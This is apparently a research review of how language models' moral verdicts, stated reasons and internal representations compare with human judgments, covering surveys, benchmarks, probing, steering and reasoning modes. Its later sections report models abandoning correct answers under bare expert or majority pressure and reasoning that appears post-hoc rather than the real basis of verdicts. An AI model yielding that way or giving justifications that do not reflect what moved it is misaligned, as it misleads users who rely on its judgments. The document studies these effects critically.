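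A narrow range of answers from an ordinary assistant-trained model is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks information about how people disagree. Such models encode much of this information, and asking them about people in general brings out more of it than asking for a verdict.

### Hedging can look like knowledge

A stated distribution can still score well for a bad reason. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) used the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions, to compare the percentages that three models stated with the probabilities the models gave each answer when choosing one. The stated percentages were closer to the human distributions because of how they were spread across the answers. The two methods were about equally good at picking out the most popular answer.

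The stated distributions were a little too flat. On a scale where 1 means that all options are equally common, they scored 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.77 for people and only 0.17 to 0.51 for the models' answer probabilities. Flat guesses do well on divided populations, as with the respondent who always splits 50–50. One model, OLMo 3.1, had seen almost no Mongolian text, but when no country was named, its stated opinions matched Mongolia's more closely than those of all but one of the 66 countries and regions. This was because Mongolian opinion happened to be spread almost evenly across the options.

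The two methods also disagreed on 37% of the questions, where the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model would give when told to answer as a member of the group. Liu and colleagues treat the stated percentages as the model's knowledge and its answer probabilities as its behaviour. Someone who asks a chatbot for a verdict gets the behaviour, so accurate stated percentages are weak evidence of the advice users receive.

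### Assistant training and divided questions

The same caution applies to the earlier finding from SimBench that assistant training helps on questions with consensus and hurts on divided ones. The effect changed from help to harm at a split of about 76 to 24, so roughly half of the Reddit dilemmas are in the range where the training didn't help. But spread-out answers are automatically closer to those of a divided population, and concentrated answers to those of a united one, so part of this pattern could appear even if assistant training didn't change what the model knows about people.

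Hu and colleagues tried to separate the two influences statistically. They estimate that assistant training directly raised scores by 6.46 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered them by 1.74 points by narrowing the predicted distributions. On these estimates, the loss on divided questions is smaller than the general gain. The estimates depend on the statistical model's assumptions and on the different methods used to read distributions from base models and assistants.

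That difference in method probably made the assistant-trained models look better. When Hu and colleagues also read the answer probabilities of several assistants, every one did much worse, and many scored far below zero. The damage from assistant training therefore seems severe when we measure how a model itself answers, but modest when we ask it to describe how people answer. Even when they stated percentages, the assistants did worse than the base models on the most divided questions.

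### Whether a model can warn of disagreement

A model that gives one verdict on a contested question could at least indicate that people disagree, and Dillion and colleagues found that models have some ability to do this. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation of people's ratings correlated with the true values at 0.53, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for GPT-3.5. Even GPT-5's estimates account for only 28% of the variation in disagreement between scenarios, so they roughly separate more contested acts from less contested ones but are often wrong about a particular act.

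All three models were also less confident in their ratings of scenarios on which people disagreed more. The correlation between confidence and disagreement ranged from -0.22 for GPT-3.5 to -0.44 for GPT-5.

Only the newest model, GPT-5, had confidence that was more useful for predicting errors in the whole distribution than in the average rating. When GPT-5 was more confident, its stated proportions were closer to people's (r = -0.39 between confidence and error). GPT-4o-mini's confidence was unrelated to its errors, and GPT-3.5's errors were larger when it was more confident (r = 0.28). GPT-5's confidence may simply track how much people agree, if agreement makes the distribution easier to predict.

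The family survey also gave mixed results. On individual questions in each country, Llama's error tended to be slightly lower when it was more confident (r = -0.22), while GPT-4.1's confidence was almost unrelated to its error (r = -0.04). On the questions pooled across countries, GPT-4.1's error tended to be higher when it was more confident (r = 0.35). A model's low confidence can suggest that a question divides people, but a survey is still needed when its confidence is high.

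## Same verdict, different reasons

Two people can agree that it is wrong to read a friend's diary but disagree about reading the diary of someone long dead. Someone who objects only because the friend would be hurt may see little wrong with the second case, while someone who objects to the breach of privacy may still think it is wrong. Similarly, a model that matches people's verdicts on familiar cases could go wrong on new ones because it responds to different features of the case than people do. The Reddit study found a narrower range of values in models' responses than in commenters' responses, but it compared single models with a crowd. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same list of reasons to choose from.

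### Choosing reasons from a list

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with items from ETHICS, a widely used benchmark. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, which has more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, duties, virtues, well-being and common-sense morality. In the common-sense part, a narrator describes an act and the model predicts whether it was clearly wrong. In the duties part, someone answers a request with an excuse and the model judges whether the excuse is reasonable.

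Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out moral dilemmas. Their contributors were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain, and the team discarded examples whose labels other workers disputed. A high score therefore mostly shows that a model knows the easy cases. The benchmark has also been public since 2020, so newer models may have learned some of its labels.

Machidon and colleagues picked 100 items from each part, preferring those that seemed to depend on a moral consideration. Three people from a pool of five judged each item afresh, as did seven models. Three were what the study calls frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2), and four were smaller open models, two from Google's Gemma family and two Slovene models based on Gemma. When annotators or models judged an everyday act wrong, they also selected one or more of ten principles,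 such as avoiding harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping and respectfulness.

The frontier models matched the majority label on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. Any two annotators agreed on 88.1% of items, so a fourth annotator like the other three would match the majority on between 88% and 93%, depending on how concentrated the disagreements are. The frontier models therefore matched the majority about as often as another person would, or slightly less often.

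To compare the principles, Machidon and colleagues used Jaccard overlap, the number of principles that two respondents both ticked divided by the number that either ticked:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a person ticks harm and promise-keeping for a broken promise, and a model ticks harm and respectfulness, they share one of the three principles ticked between them, so the overlap is 0.33. Identical choices score 1. The table shows the average overlap within and between groups.

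| Principles chosen for | Among people | Between people and models | Among frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense items | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

On common-sense items, the average overlap is 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a model and a person, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the mismatch between a model and a person would therefore also appear between two people.

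Still, as with the common-sense statements, a good record should match people's answers better than one more person's would. Suppose three people tick harm alone, harm and respectfulness, and harm and promise-keeping. Their average overlap with each other is 0.44, but a model that ticks only harm, the one reason they share, overlaps with them by 0.67 on average. The seven models fell below the human figure. The frontier models alone may have done better, since 0.35 also includes the open models. Any model that ticks more principles than people do also scores lower, even if it includes all of theirs.

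People and frontier models both chose harm most often, at 41.3% of people's choices and 34.7% of the models'. The frontier models chose respectfulness more often than people did (25.7% against 18.4%), and promise-keeping and truthfulness less often. On the items about duties, people chose promise-keeping most often (26.9%), while models again chose it much less often and were more likely to choose respectfulness instead.

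The excuses produced a larger difference. In one item, a driver at a toll booth is asked about paying cash and replies that he doesn't have to because he stole the car. Everyone rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators classed it as irrelevant to the toll, while all the models classed it as morally wrong. Across these items, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The models' answers seem to be based on the theft itself rather than on whether it cancels the duty to pay, though the models may also have applied the category "morally wrong" more broadly than the annotators did.

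The differences in principles could be partly cultural. All five annotators had a broadly Central European background, while the models were trained on text from many countries, so another group of people might also have overlapped with these five by less than 0.42. Distinguishing a bias in the models from a habit of this group would require a larger and more varied set of annotators.

### People's reasons can come afterwards too

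The reason a person or model gives for a verdict may not be what produced it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told participants about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. *Stranger than Fiction* recounts that most participants judged this wrong but struggled to explain why. Some predicted, contrary to the story, that it would ruin the relationship. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He argued that people usually reach a verdict by quick intuition and then reason to justify it.

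*Just wrong?* reports the same effect in Chinese, Indian and mainly Middle Eastern and North African samples, so it isn't limited to Western students. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the effect. Kurt Gray, one of the psychologists behind the 2023 comparison of moral ratings, is among those who think participants do apply a principle, because they perceive harm even in stories written to exclude it.

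Dumbfounding is also a poor guide to moral judgment in general. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* points out that it typically concerns harmless taboos, which people learn to condemn without ever discussing why. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Haidt's own team predicted that participants would instead calmly weigh both sides of a story about stealing to save a loved one's life. *Moral judgment as information processing* adds that most evidence of people reasoning towards a favoured conclusion comes from their judgments about themselves. People argue about broken promises and bad excuses all the time, so their reasons for those verdicts are probably better founded than their reasons for condemning incest.

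Even so, the overlap scores compare explanations, and neither side's explanations are a reliable record of what moved it. Machidon and colleagues accept this and treat the ticked principles only as the grounds that people and models express. (Whether the reasoning a model writes out before answering causes its answer is a separate question.)

### Changing the case instead of asking why

Researchers can change a feature of a case and see whether the verdict changes, which avoids relying on stated reasons. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did this with models from 2023 and earlier. It used 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers that varied features known to influence people's judgments. 144 stories were about whether someone caused an outcome, and 62 were about whether an act was morally permissible. For each story, 25 people answered yes or no.

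Two experts then labelled the features of every story. The causal features included whether an event broke a norm, whether the agent knew the relevant facts, and whether she acted or failed to act. The moral features included whether the harm was avoidable, whether it was a means to the good outcome or a side effect, and whether the agent used personal force, such as pushing someone. Intention was not a separate feature, but the distinction between means and side effects comes close to it.

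The effect of a feature is the share of "yes" answers with the feature minus the share without it. In an invented example, 20% of people call a harmful act permissible when the harm was avoidable, and 45% do when it would have happened anyway, so the effect of inevitability is 25 points. A model that gives "permissible" a 5% probability in both cases matches the majority verdict each time, but inevitability has no effect on its answers. This method doesn't require people to explain their answers, so it also works for influences they can't put into words.

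In the real stories, people were about 25 points more likely to name an event as a cause if it was abnormal. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 had an even stronger tendency to do this. People also tend to blame events that break a rule more than events that are merely unusual. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 shared this tendency, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT had a strong opposite tendency. On the moral stories, only ChatGPT and GPT-4 resembled people in judging harm by personal force less acceptable. People found harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means, but no model showed a clear preference. Models with similar overall scores could therefore be responding to quite different factors in the stories.

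The overall scores were misleading in another way. Nie and colleagues counted a story as ambiguous when 40% to 60% of people answered yes. GPT-4 put 42% of the moral stories in the right class (yes, no or ambiguous), but always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 47%. For another GPT-3.5 model, an automatic search found that adding the sentence "James is a consequentialist" raised the score from 32% to 40%. But the model's ability to tell clearly permissible acts from clearly impermissible ones fell from well above chance to slightly below it.

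The estimates for single features are rough because the 62 moral stories came from four papers and differed in many ways at once. An apparent effect of personal force could be partly due to other differences between the stories. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) used a cleaner design, in which each dilemma has a basic version and versions that change one thing. For example, in one basic version the only way to save some hostages is to kill a gang leader, and another version makes the hostages your family.

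Nearly all of the 22 models tested became more willing to break the moral rule when a version of a dilemma stressed the good consequences, described suffering vividly or involved someone close. Most of the shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points. Among 132 people judging 20 of the dilemmas, closeness had the largest effect (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and consequences (8.3). Consequences had the largest effect on most models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and closeness.

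Sauter and Schirmer also found that a model could agree with people on the basic dilemmas without its judgments shifting on the same dilemmas as theirs. This finding is less secure because it is hard to tell from the data which dilemmas moved people most. If every participant judged all 20 dilemmas, about 33 people saw each version. The difference between two groups of that size is uncertain by about 12 points, which is as large as the average human shift.

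Models may also respond to features that people ignore. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that adding an emotion such as pride or fear to a situation shifted how acceptable seven models rated it, with larger shifts in smaller models. Human annotators showed no such systematic shift.

### When nobody points out what matters

Whoever writes a short scenario has already done part of the moral reasoning by choosing which facts to include. "She opened her friend's diary without asking" contains little except what matters morally. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral abilities and found that almost all used such scenarios. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. Thirty-three had models justify their verdicts, but none tested whether a justification was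 the real basis of the verdict.

To find out what happens without this help, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (*Discerning What Matters*, 2026) ran two experiments with six models from 2024 and early 2025. The models and a group of lay people answered the same questions about 12 cases. They had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and name any missing information. About 590 other people then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one on each of these five skills.

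The first experiment used published scenarios. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any skill, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five. The second experiment used 12 unpublished stories. The team had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language and left the relevant facts among irrelevant details. They also added answers by professional philosophers.

The researchers gave each respondent a strength, β, with lay people set at 0. The chance that a model's answer beats a lay person's is then 1 / (1 + e^(−β)). This converts their results for identifying relevant features into percentages, where 50% means the two are equally good:

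| Model | Published scenarios | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also became significantly worse than lay people at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from lay people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The models' weakness therefore seems to be in noticing what matters, although even Claude's answers won about four in ten comparisons.

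The experiments don't isolate the cause, because the second set of stories was both new and less tidy. The models may have done better on the published scenarios because they had read them in training. The human answers were also not typical, since the researchers chose the best of several for each case but used each model's first answer. The philosophers' answers did no better than the lay people's, so either moral philosophers have no advantage on such cases or ordinary judges don't recognise it. If the judges miss expertise, they may miss other differences in quality too.

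Lazar later defended a more favourable view of models in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026). The paper re-examined a benchmark for which philosophers had listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. On 100 dilemmas, the free-form answers of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 68% to 72% of the available score. When the models were given the philosophers' task of writing these lists, their lists captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points and added many others. Free-form answers therefore understate the range of considerations a model can name.

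But Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81%, and Mistral 7B captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either even small models have stored most of the relevant considerations, or the AI judge counted rather general points as matches. Listing many considerations is also easier than picking the two that most people would pick. The dilemmas were carefully written, so the result doesn't rebut the second experiment, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that models may still fail in messier settings.

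### Endorsed principles and concrete verdicts

If models apply the principles they endorse, researchers could infer their verdicts by asking about their principles. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two questionnaires. One asks how relevant general considerations are, such as whether someone acted unfairly. The other asks how wrong particular acts are, including the marathon shortcut and the copied exam answers from the rewording test. In people, the first questionnaire accounted for 17% to 38% of the variation in answers to the second. In GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, it accounted for about 10% at most.

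Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy, but the comparison is unfair. The human figures describe differences between people, some of whom care more about fairness than others, whereas the model figures describe differences between repeated runs of one model. If one perfectly principled person filled in both questionnaires a hundred times, her small slips on the first would not predict her slips on the second, so her figure would also be near zero.

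*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models and 47 people gave ten values, such as security and benevolence, the same priority in a questionnaire as in choices between actions. The choices came from 3,000 situations in which Reddit users had asked for advice. The correlation between declared and chosen values averaged 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. With only ten values, that difference is too small to mean much, so the link between principles and choices is loose in people as well as in models.

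The models' choices were also very close to people's on average (r = 0.99), although individual people varied widely and the models hardly differed from one another. Part of this agreement may come from how the options were written. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote an action for each value, and if the actions that served power or pleasure were bad advice, people and models would both have avoided them whatever they valued.

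The gap also appears when a model has to act. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) asked models which option was right for someone else and then, in a separate conversation, put them in that person's place with the same options. It concludes that assistant training determines whether a model acts on its own judgment. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit and Zhang, 2026) compared the values that models stated with the dialogue those models wrote for 4,941 scenarios. The two often did not match, even when the models reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue brought it closer to the stated values more reliably than intervening in the reasoning did.

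## Quick judgments and step-by-step reasoning

Most people who read that someone secretly opened a friend's diary disapprove at once. A language model can also answer at once if the prompt asks for only a yes or a no. The first word of its reply is then the verdict, with no written reasoning before it. Such an answer is the closest a model comes to an intuition in the sense used here. Many current models can also write hundreds or thousands of tokens of step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and their verdict may then be different.

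Psychologists often divide human thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) applies this distinction to language models. A model computes each token in a single pass through its layers, which resembles System 1. But the text it has already written is part of the input to each pass, so it can use that text like a notepad, to split up a problem or check an assumption. Hagendorff and colleagues compare this use of text to System 2.

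The analogy to fast and slow human thinking is loose, because a model produces every token of its reasoning by the same process as a quick answer and has no separate slow system. Its quick answers may also draw on other people's deliberation, since the training text includes the conclusions of essays and court rulings as well as gut reactions. The length of a model's reasoning also matches human effort only weakly. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Gemini 3 reasoned at greater length about questions on which people's answers varied more (a correlation of 0.50), but no model's reasoning length correlated above 0.25 with the time people took to answer.

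### Reading a judgment from a model's activations

If a model makes a quick judgment, that judgment should be detectable inside the model before any reasoning appears. Researchers look for it in the activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. They usually use a linear probe, which separates two groups of activations with a straight boundary. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that simple probes are better for this purpose because a more complex classifier might learn to make the judgment itself instead of finding one already in the activations.

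Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built their probes in four steps.

1. Give the model 500 questions, such as whether a social act is acceptable, and record its activations at the last token before it starts to reason.
2. Let it reason and answer, then sort the recorded activations by its final answer.
3. Average each group and subtract one average from the other: w = μ(yes) − μ(no). The result, w, is a direction that leads from "no" towards "yes".
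4. Record the activations for 500 new questions and score each by how closely it points along w.

Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) before a "yes" and (−1, 2) before a "no". Then w is (4, −1). A new question that produces (2, 0) gets a score of 4 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 8, and one that produces (−1, 1) gets −5, so the probe predicts "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. Cox and colleagues also divided by the lengths of the two vectors, which doesn't change the sign of the score. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

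The idea of a moral direction in a language model predates ChatGPT. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for one in BERT, a 2018 model that learned by filling in missing words. They gave it questions such as "Should I lie?" for a set of good, neutral and bad verbs, and found the direction along which its representations of these questions varied most. They then used this direction to score 117 questions that people had answered yes or no. The scores correlated with the human answers at 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 online participants.

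Here are some of the scores, from -1 (everyone says no) to 1 (everyone says yes):

| Should I... | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| steal money? | -0.7 | -1.0 | -0.6 |
| kill time? | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| help old people? | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| eat meat? | -0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| have a gun to defend myself? | -0.7 | -0.7 | 0.0 |

BERT's score for killing time suggests that it wasn't just responding to the word "kill". But its score for helping old people was nearly neutral, and its score on meat was further from the online participants' answers than the students' answers were. The direction also depended on the choice of verbs. With randomly chosen verbs, the scores correlated at best moderately with people's answers, so the researchers' own sense of which verbs were good and bad had helped to find the direction.

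Newer work finds moral information in models without assistant training. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined seven base models and their assistant-trained versions. They calculated a direction for each of the five concerns in a common version of moral foundations theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), then tested it on human-labelled Reddit posts. All five directions worked to some extent in every base model. Assistant training strengthened some and weakened others. For example, it made care easier to detect in Llama 3.1 8B and all five concerns harder to detect in Qwen2.5 7B.

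The qualifier "to some extent" is important because Yu and colleagues report only that every AUC in the base models was above 0.55. An AUC measures a probe's accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These directions also identify what a post is about rather than whether the act in it is wrong. In earlier work summarised in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), a probe could tell moral from neutral content in the first layer of OLMo-2, early in its training. That layer has hardly combined the words of a sentence, so the probe may have relied mostly on vocabulary.

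Cox and colleagues' probes are more directly relevant to verdicts. The team tested five small assistant-trained models from 2024 on tasks that included logic problems and items about social acceptability from *Social Chemistry 101*. The table shows how accurate each model was without and with reasoning, and how well the probe predicted its final answer before the reasoning began.

| Model | Acceptability, accuracy | Acceptability, probe AUC | Logic, accuracy | Logic, probe AUC |
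|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.6% → 81.2% | 0.996 | 62.4% → 62.2% | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.8% → 88.6% | 0.996 | 65.4% → 89.6% | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 85.8% → 85.4% | 0.993 | 64.2% → 67.6% | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.0% → 86.6% | 0.998 | 72.4% → 83.2% | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.0% → 86.4% | 0.998 | 78.4% → 88.6% | 0.778 |

On the social items, the probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the model wrote any reasoning, and reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 points. On the logic problems, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 9.7 points and the probe's predictions were much less accurate, presumably because the models worked out many of those answers as they wrote. At least in small models, ordinary social judgments behave more like quick judgments than logical deductions do.

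### Information a model may not use

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a probe can find information in a model's activations that has no influence on the model's answer. For the acceptability items, the probe may not have found a decision. If a model nearly always rates theft as unacceptable, a probe that detects theft will predict the model's answer very well, even if the activations so far encode only what the sentence is about.

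Researchers can test for influence by changing the activations, which they call steering. They add a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + α × w

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". When Cox and colleagues did this, the models often reversed their answers, and more often than when the researchers added a random direction of the same size. The comparison is necessary because any large disturbance can reduce a model to guessing, which reverses about half its answers to yes-or-no questions.

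Yu and colleagues steered models as they filled in a questionnaire about moral values. Adding the direction for a concern raised the model's score for that concern and subtracting it lowered the score, with a nearly linear effect for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern. They steered each model at the layer where steering worked best, so the effect at a typical layer would have been smaller.

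Steering shows that strengthening a direction can change a model's answer, but researchers have to remove the direction to find out how much the model normally relies on it. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, did this using 227 pairs of short phrases, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally, while others differed in prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence. When asked which kind of standard a pair involved, the 14 models favored the human annotators' answer 81% to 92% of the time, so they clearly had the information. The team removed the direction that carried this information in eight models. In seven of them, this weakened the preference for the morally better phrase by only 2% to 11%.

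Other components mattered much more. Liga and colleagues identified ten attention heads in each model that strongly affected moral answers. Attention heads are parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words. Removing the ten heads' output cut the preference by a fifth to a quarter. On scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, removing it eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. The same heads mattered just as much for judging rudeness or imprudence as for judging moral wrongs.

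These models therefore seem to reach moral verdicts using components that rate things as good or bad by many kinds of standard, and to make little use of the information that a question is a moral one. A model can still serve as a record of common judgment this way, because only its verdicts have to be right. But finding a "moral" direction in a model is weak evidence that the model uses that direction to answer moral questions.

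### Trick questions

Some questions have a tempting wrong answer, which makes it easier to tell a quick judgment from a considered one. Suppose the number of bats in a cave doubles every day and the cave is full after 60 days. When was it half full? Many people say 30 days, but the answer is 59. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 150 new problems of this kind and gave them to ten OpenAI models, with 455 people answering a sample. These are some of the results:

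| Respondent | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| text-davinci-003 (2022) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (2023) | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 (2023) | 96% | 0% |

The smallest and oldest models mostly gave nonsensical or evasive answers. As models improved, they began to make the same mistake people make. Text-davinci-003, whose moral ratings closely matched people's, made it more often than people did. The chat models that followed largely stopped making it. A second test, which used questions with a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah), showed a similar pattern.

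Reasoning explains part of the change. The chat models usually wrote out their working, while text-davinci-003 replied with a few words. When the researchers told text-davinci-003 to use algebra, its correct answers rose from 5% to 28% and its tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%. But many of its attempts at algebra failed, and other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%.

The chat models didn't depend on written reasoning, though. When Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer, it was still right 88% of the time, and ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as it had without that instruction. In people, we would call that a well-trained intuition, and examples can produce something like it in a model. After seeing 30 solved problems of one type, text-davinci-003 went from 0% to 78% correct on that type without writing out any reasoning. The chat models may have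 been trained on many such problems.

A model that gets these problems right matches people's answers less well. Most people gave the tempting wrong answer. Text-davinci-003 usually gave it too, but ChatGPT-4 never did.

### The same moral questions in both modes

Users can switch reasoning on or off in many current models, so researchers can compare the two modes in the same model. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, three times in each mode. The models also had to name the ethical framework behind each verdict, such as utilitarian (judging acts by their results) or deontological (judging them by duties and rules).

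| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning rarely changed a verdict, and these figures probably overstate its effect. When a model answered the same scenario three times in the same mode, its verdicts conflicted on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, so some of the changes are ordinary variation between runs. Madur used light reasoning settings, and Claude's 33 tokens are only a sentence or two. The models also wrote such different amounts that comparing their results is not very informative.

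The five models disagreed about 21 scenarios when they answered immediately, but agreed more when they reasoned step by step. The average number of agreeing pairs of models, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Some of that rise was to be expected because Madur selected these scenarios for the disagreement in the quick answers, so a second quick run would probably have shown less disagreement too. Madur collected no human judgments, so we don't know whether the models' answers also became closer to people's.

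Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, did have human data, which came from an earlier study. In their scenarios, two patients need the same kidney, and one has damaged his health through drinking, smoking or something similar. They tested 12 models, seven of which could run with reasoning on or off, making 19 versions in all.

Models rated the patient's responsibility for his behaviour at 4.43 on a five-point scale, and people rated it at 4.42. Without reasoning, models held him less responsible than people did for his illness and for losing the kidney. Reasoning raised the responsibility ratings in five of the seven models, which generally brought models closer to people. The average increase was more than 0.7 points in Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash.

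When asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose the patient who had done nothing to harm his health. Models without reasoning chose him only 24.7% of the time and models with reasoning 9.4%, and most chose at random instead. The two groups don't contain all the same models, but reasoning didn't bring the seven matched models any closer to the human choice. The models also rated deciding by the patient's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale).

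So in the same scenario, reasoning moved models' answers closer to people's on one question and, if anything, further away on the next. A test with only the responsibility question would not have shown this.

A third comparison concerns the claim that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked four OpenAI models about pushing a person off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five others. When the case was fully described, the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 answered yes 71% and 43% of the time, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did. But when the question was whether pushing is morally permissible, GPT-4o-mini answered yes 92% of the time without any reasoning. Himmelreich also compared different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning, so differences in training could explain the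 gap.

### What reasoning does to the spread of answers

Reasoning before answering could make a model more decisive on questions that divide people. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using questions about whether one sentence follows from another or which of two explanations fits better. The questions aren't moral, but 100 people answered each one, so the response distributions are unusually reliable.

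In 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, the model's answer probabilities were closer to the human distribution after reasoning than before. This is only partial evidence that reasoning helps, because all seven models were trained to reason first and may do unusually badly when they must answer immediately. On one of the three datasets, five of the seven models matched the majority label less often after reasoning.

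Chen and colleagues then gave each model reasoning written by other models. On the dataset they describe in most detail, the source of the reasoning accounted for 99% of the variation in how often models matched the majority label. But the model reading it accounted for most of the variation (83%) in distance from the human distribution. The reasoning determined which answer the model ranked first, while the probabilities of the other answers changed little from what the model had learned in training.

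Other results are less favourable to reasoning. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared ordinary chat models with models trained to reason at length through rewards for answers that a program can check. The reasoning models were significantly worse at predicting how people would divide on items with strong disagreement, and making them reason for longer rarely helped. Ordinary chat models, however, did better when told to reason briefly before answering. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), models answered a survey in the role of invented people. More reasoning narrowed the range of answers and made them a worse match for human answers, apparently because the model's reasoning stuck to a single justification.

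These findings are compatible if the effect of reasoning depends on what the model reasons about. A model that has to predict how a group will divide can use its reasoning to consider why people might disagree, while a model that answers as a single person uses it to settle on an answer. In the Reddit study, where models gave their own verdicts, the reasoning model o1 was only slightly closer to the commenters than GPT-4o-mini.

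### Yielding to experts and majorities

Reasoning before answering can make a model more likely to abandon a sound judgment under pressure. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) took moral questions from ETHICS and added a remark that experts, or most people, favored one of the two answers. The remark gave no reasons. When it was worded strongly, GPT-4o abandoned an answer that agreed with the benchmark 13.1% of the time without reasoning and 34.1% of the time when it reasoned first.

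These rates seem to combine remarks about experts with remarks about majorities, so they don't isolate the effect of citing an authority. GPT-4o was also more likely to give up answers that disagreed with the benchmark when it reasoned (31.3%, up from 15.3%). Across nine models, the average rate of giving up a correct answer rose from 37.1% to 50.7%, though it fell in three of them.

Kim and Flanigan's data can't support their conclusion that models follow good and bad moral pressure alike. Before any pressure, GPT-4o matched the benchmark on only 48.6% of the moral questions, where guessing would give 50%. Schramowski and colleagues' method, using the much weaker BERT, picked the better of two contrasting acts 84% of the time on one part of the same benchmark. Kim and Flanigan's questions probably had a faulty format or faulty labels. If the labels are unrelated to a model's answers, they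 don't separate good pressure from bad, and we would expect the model to follow both at equal rates.

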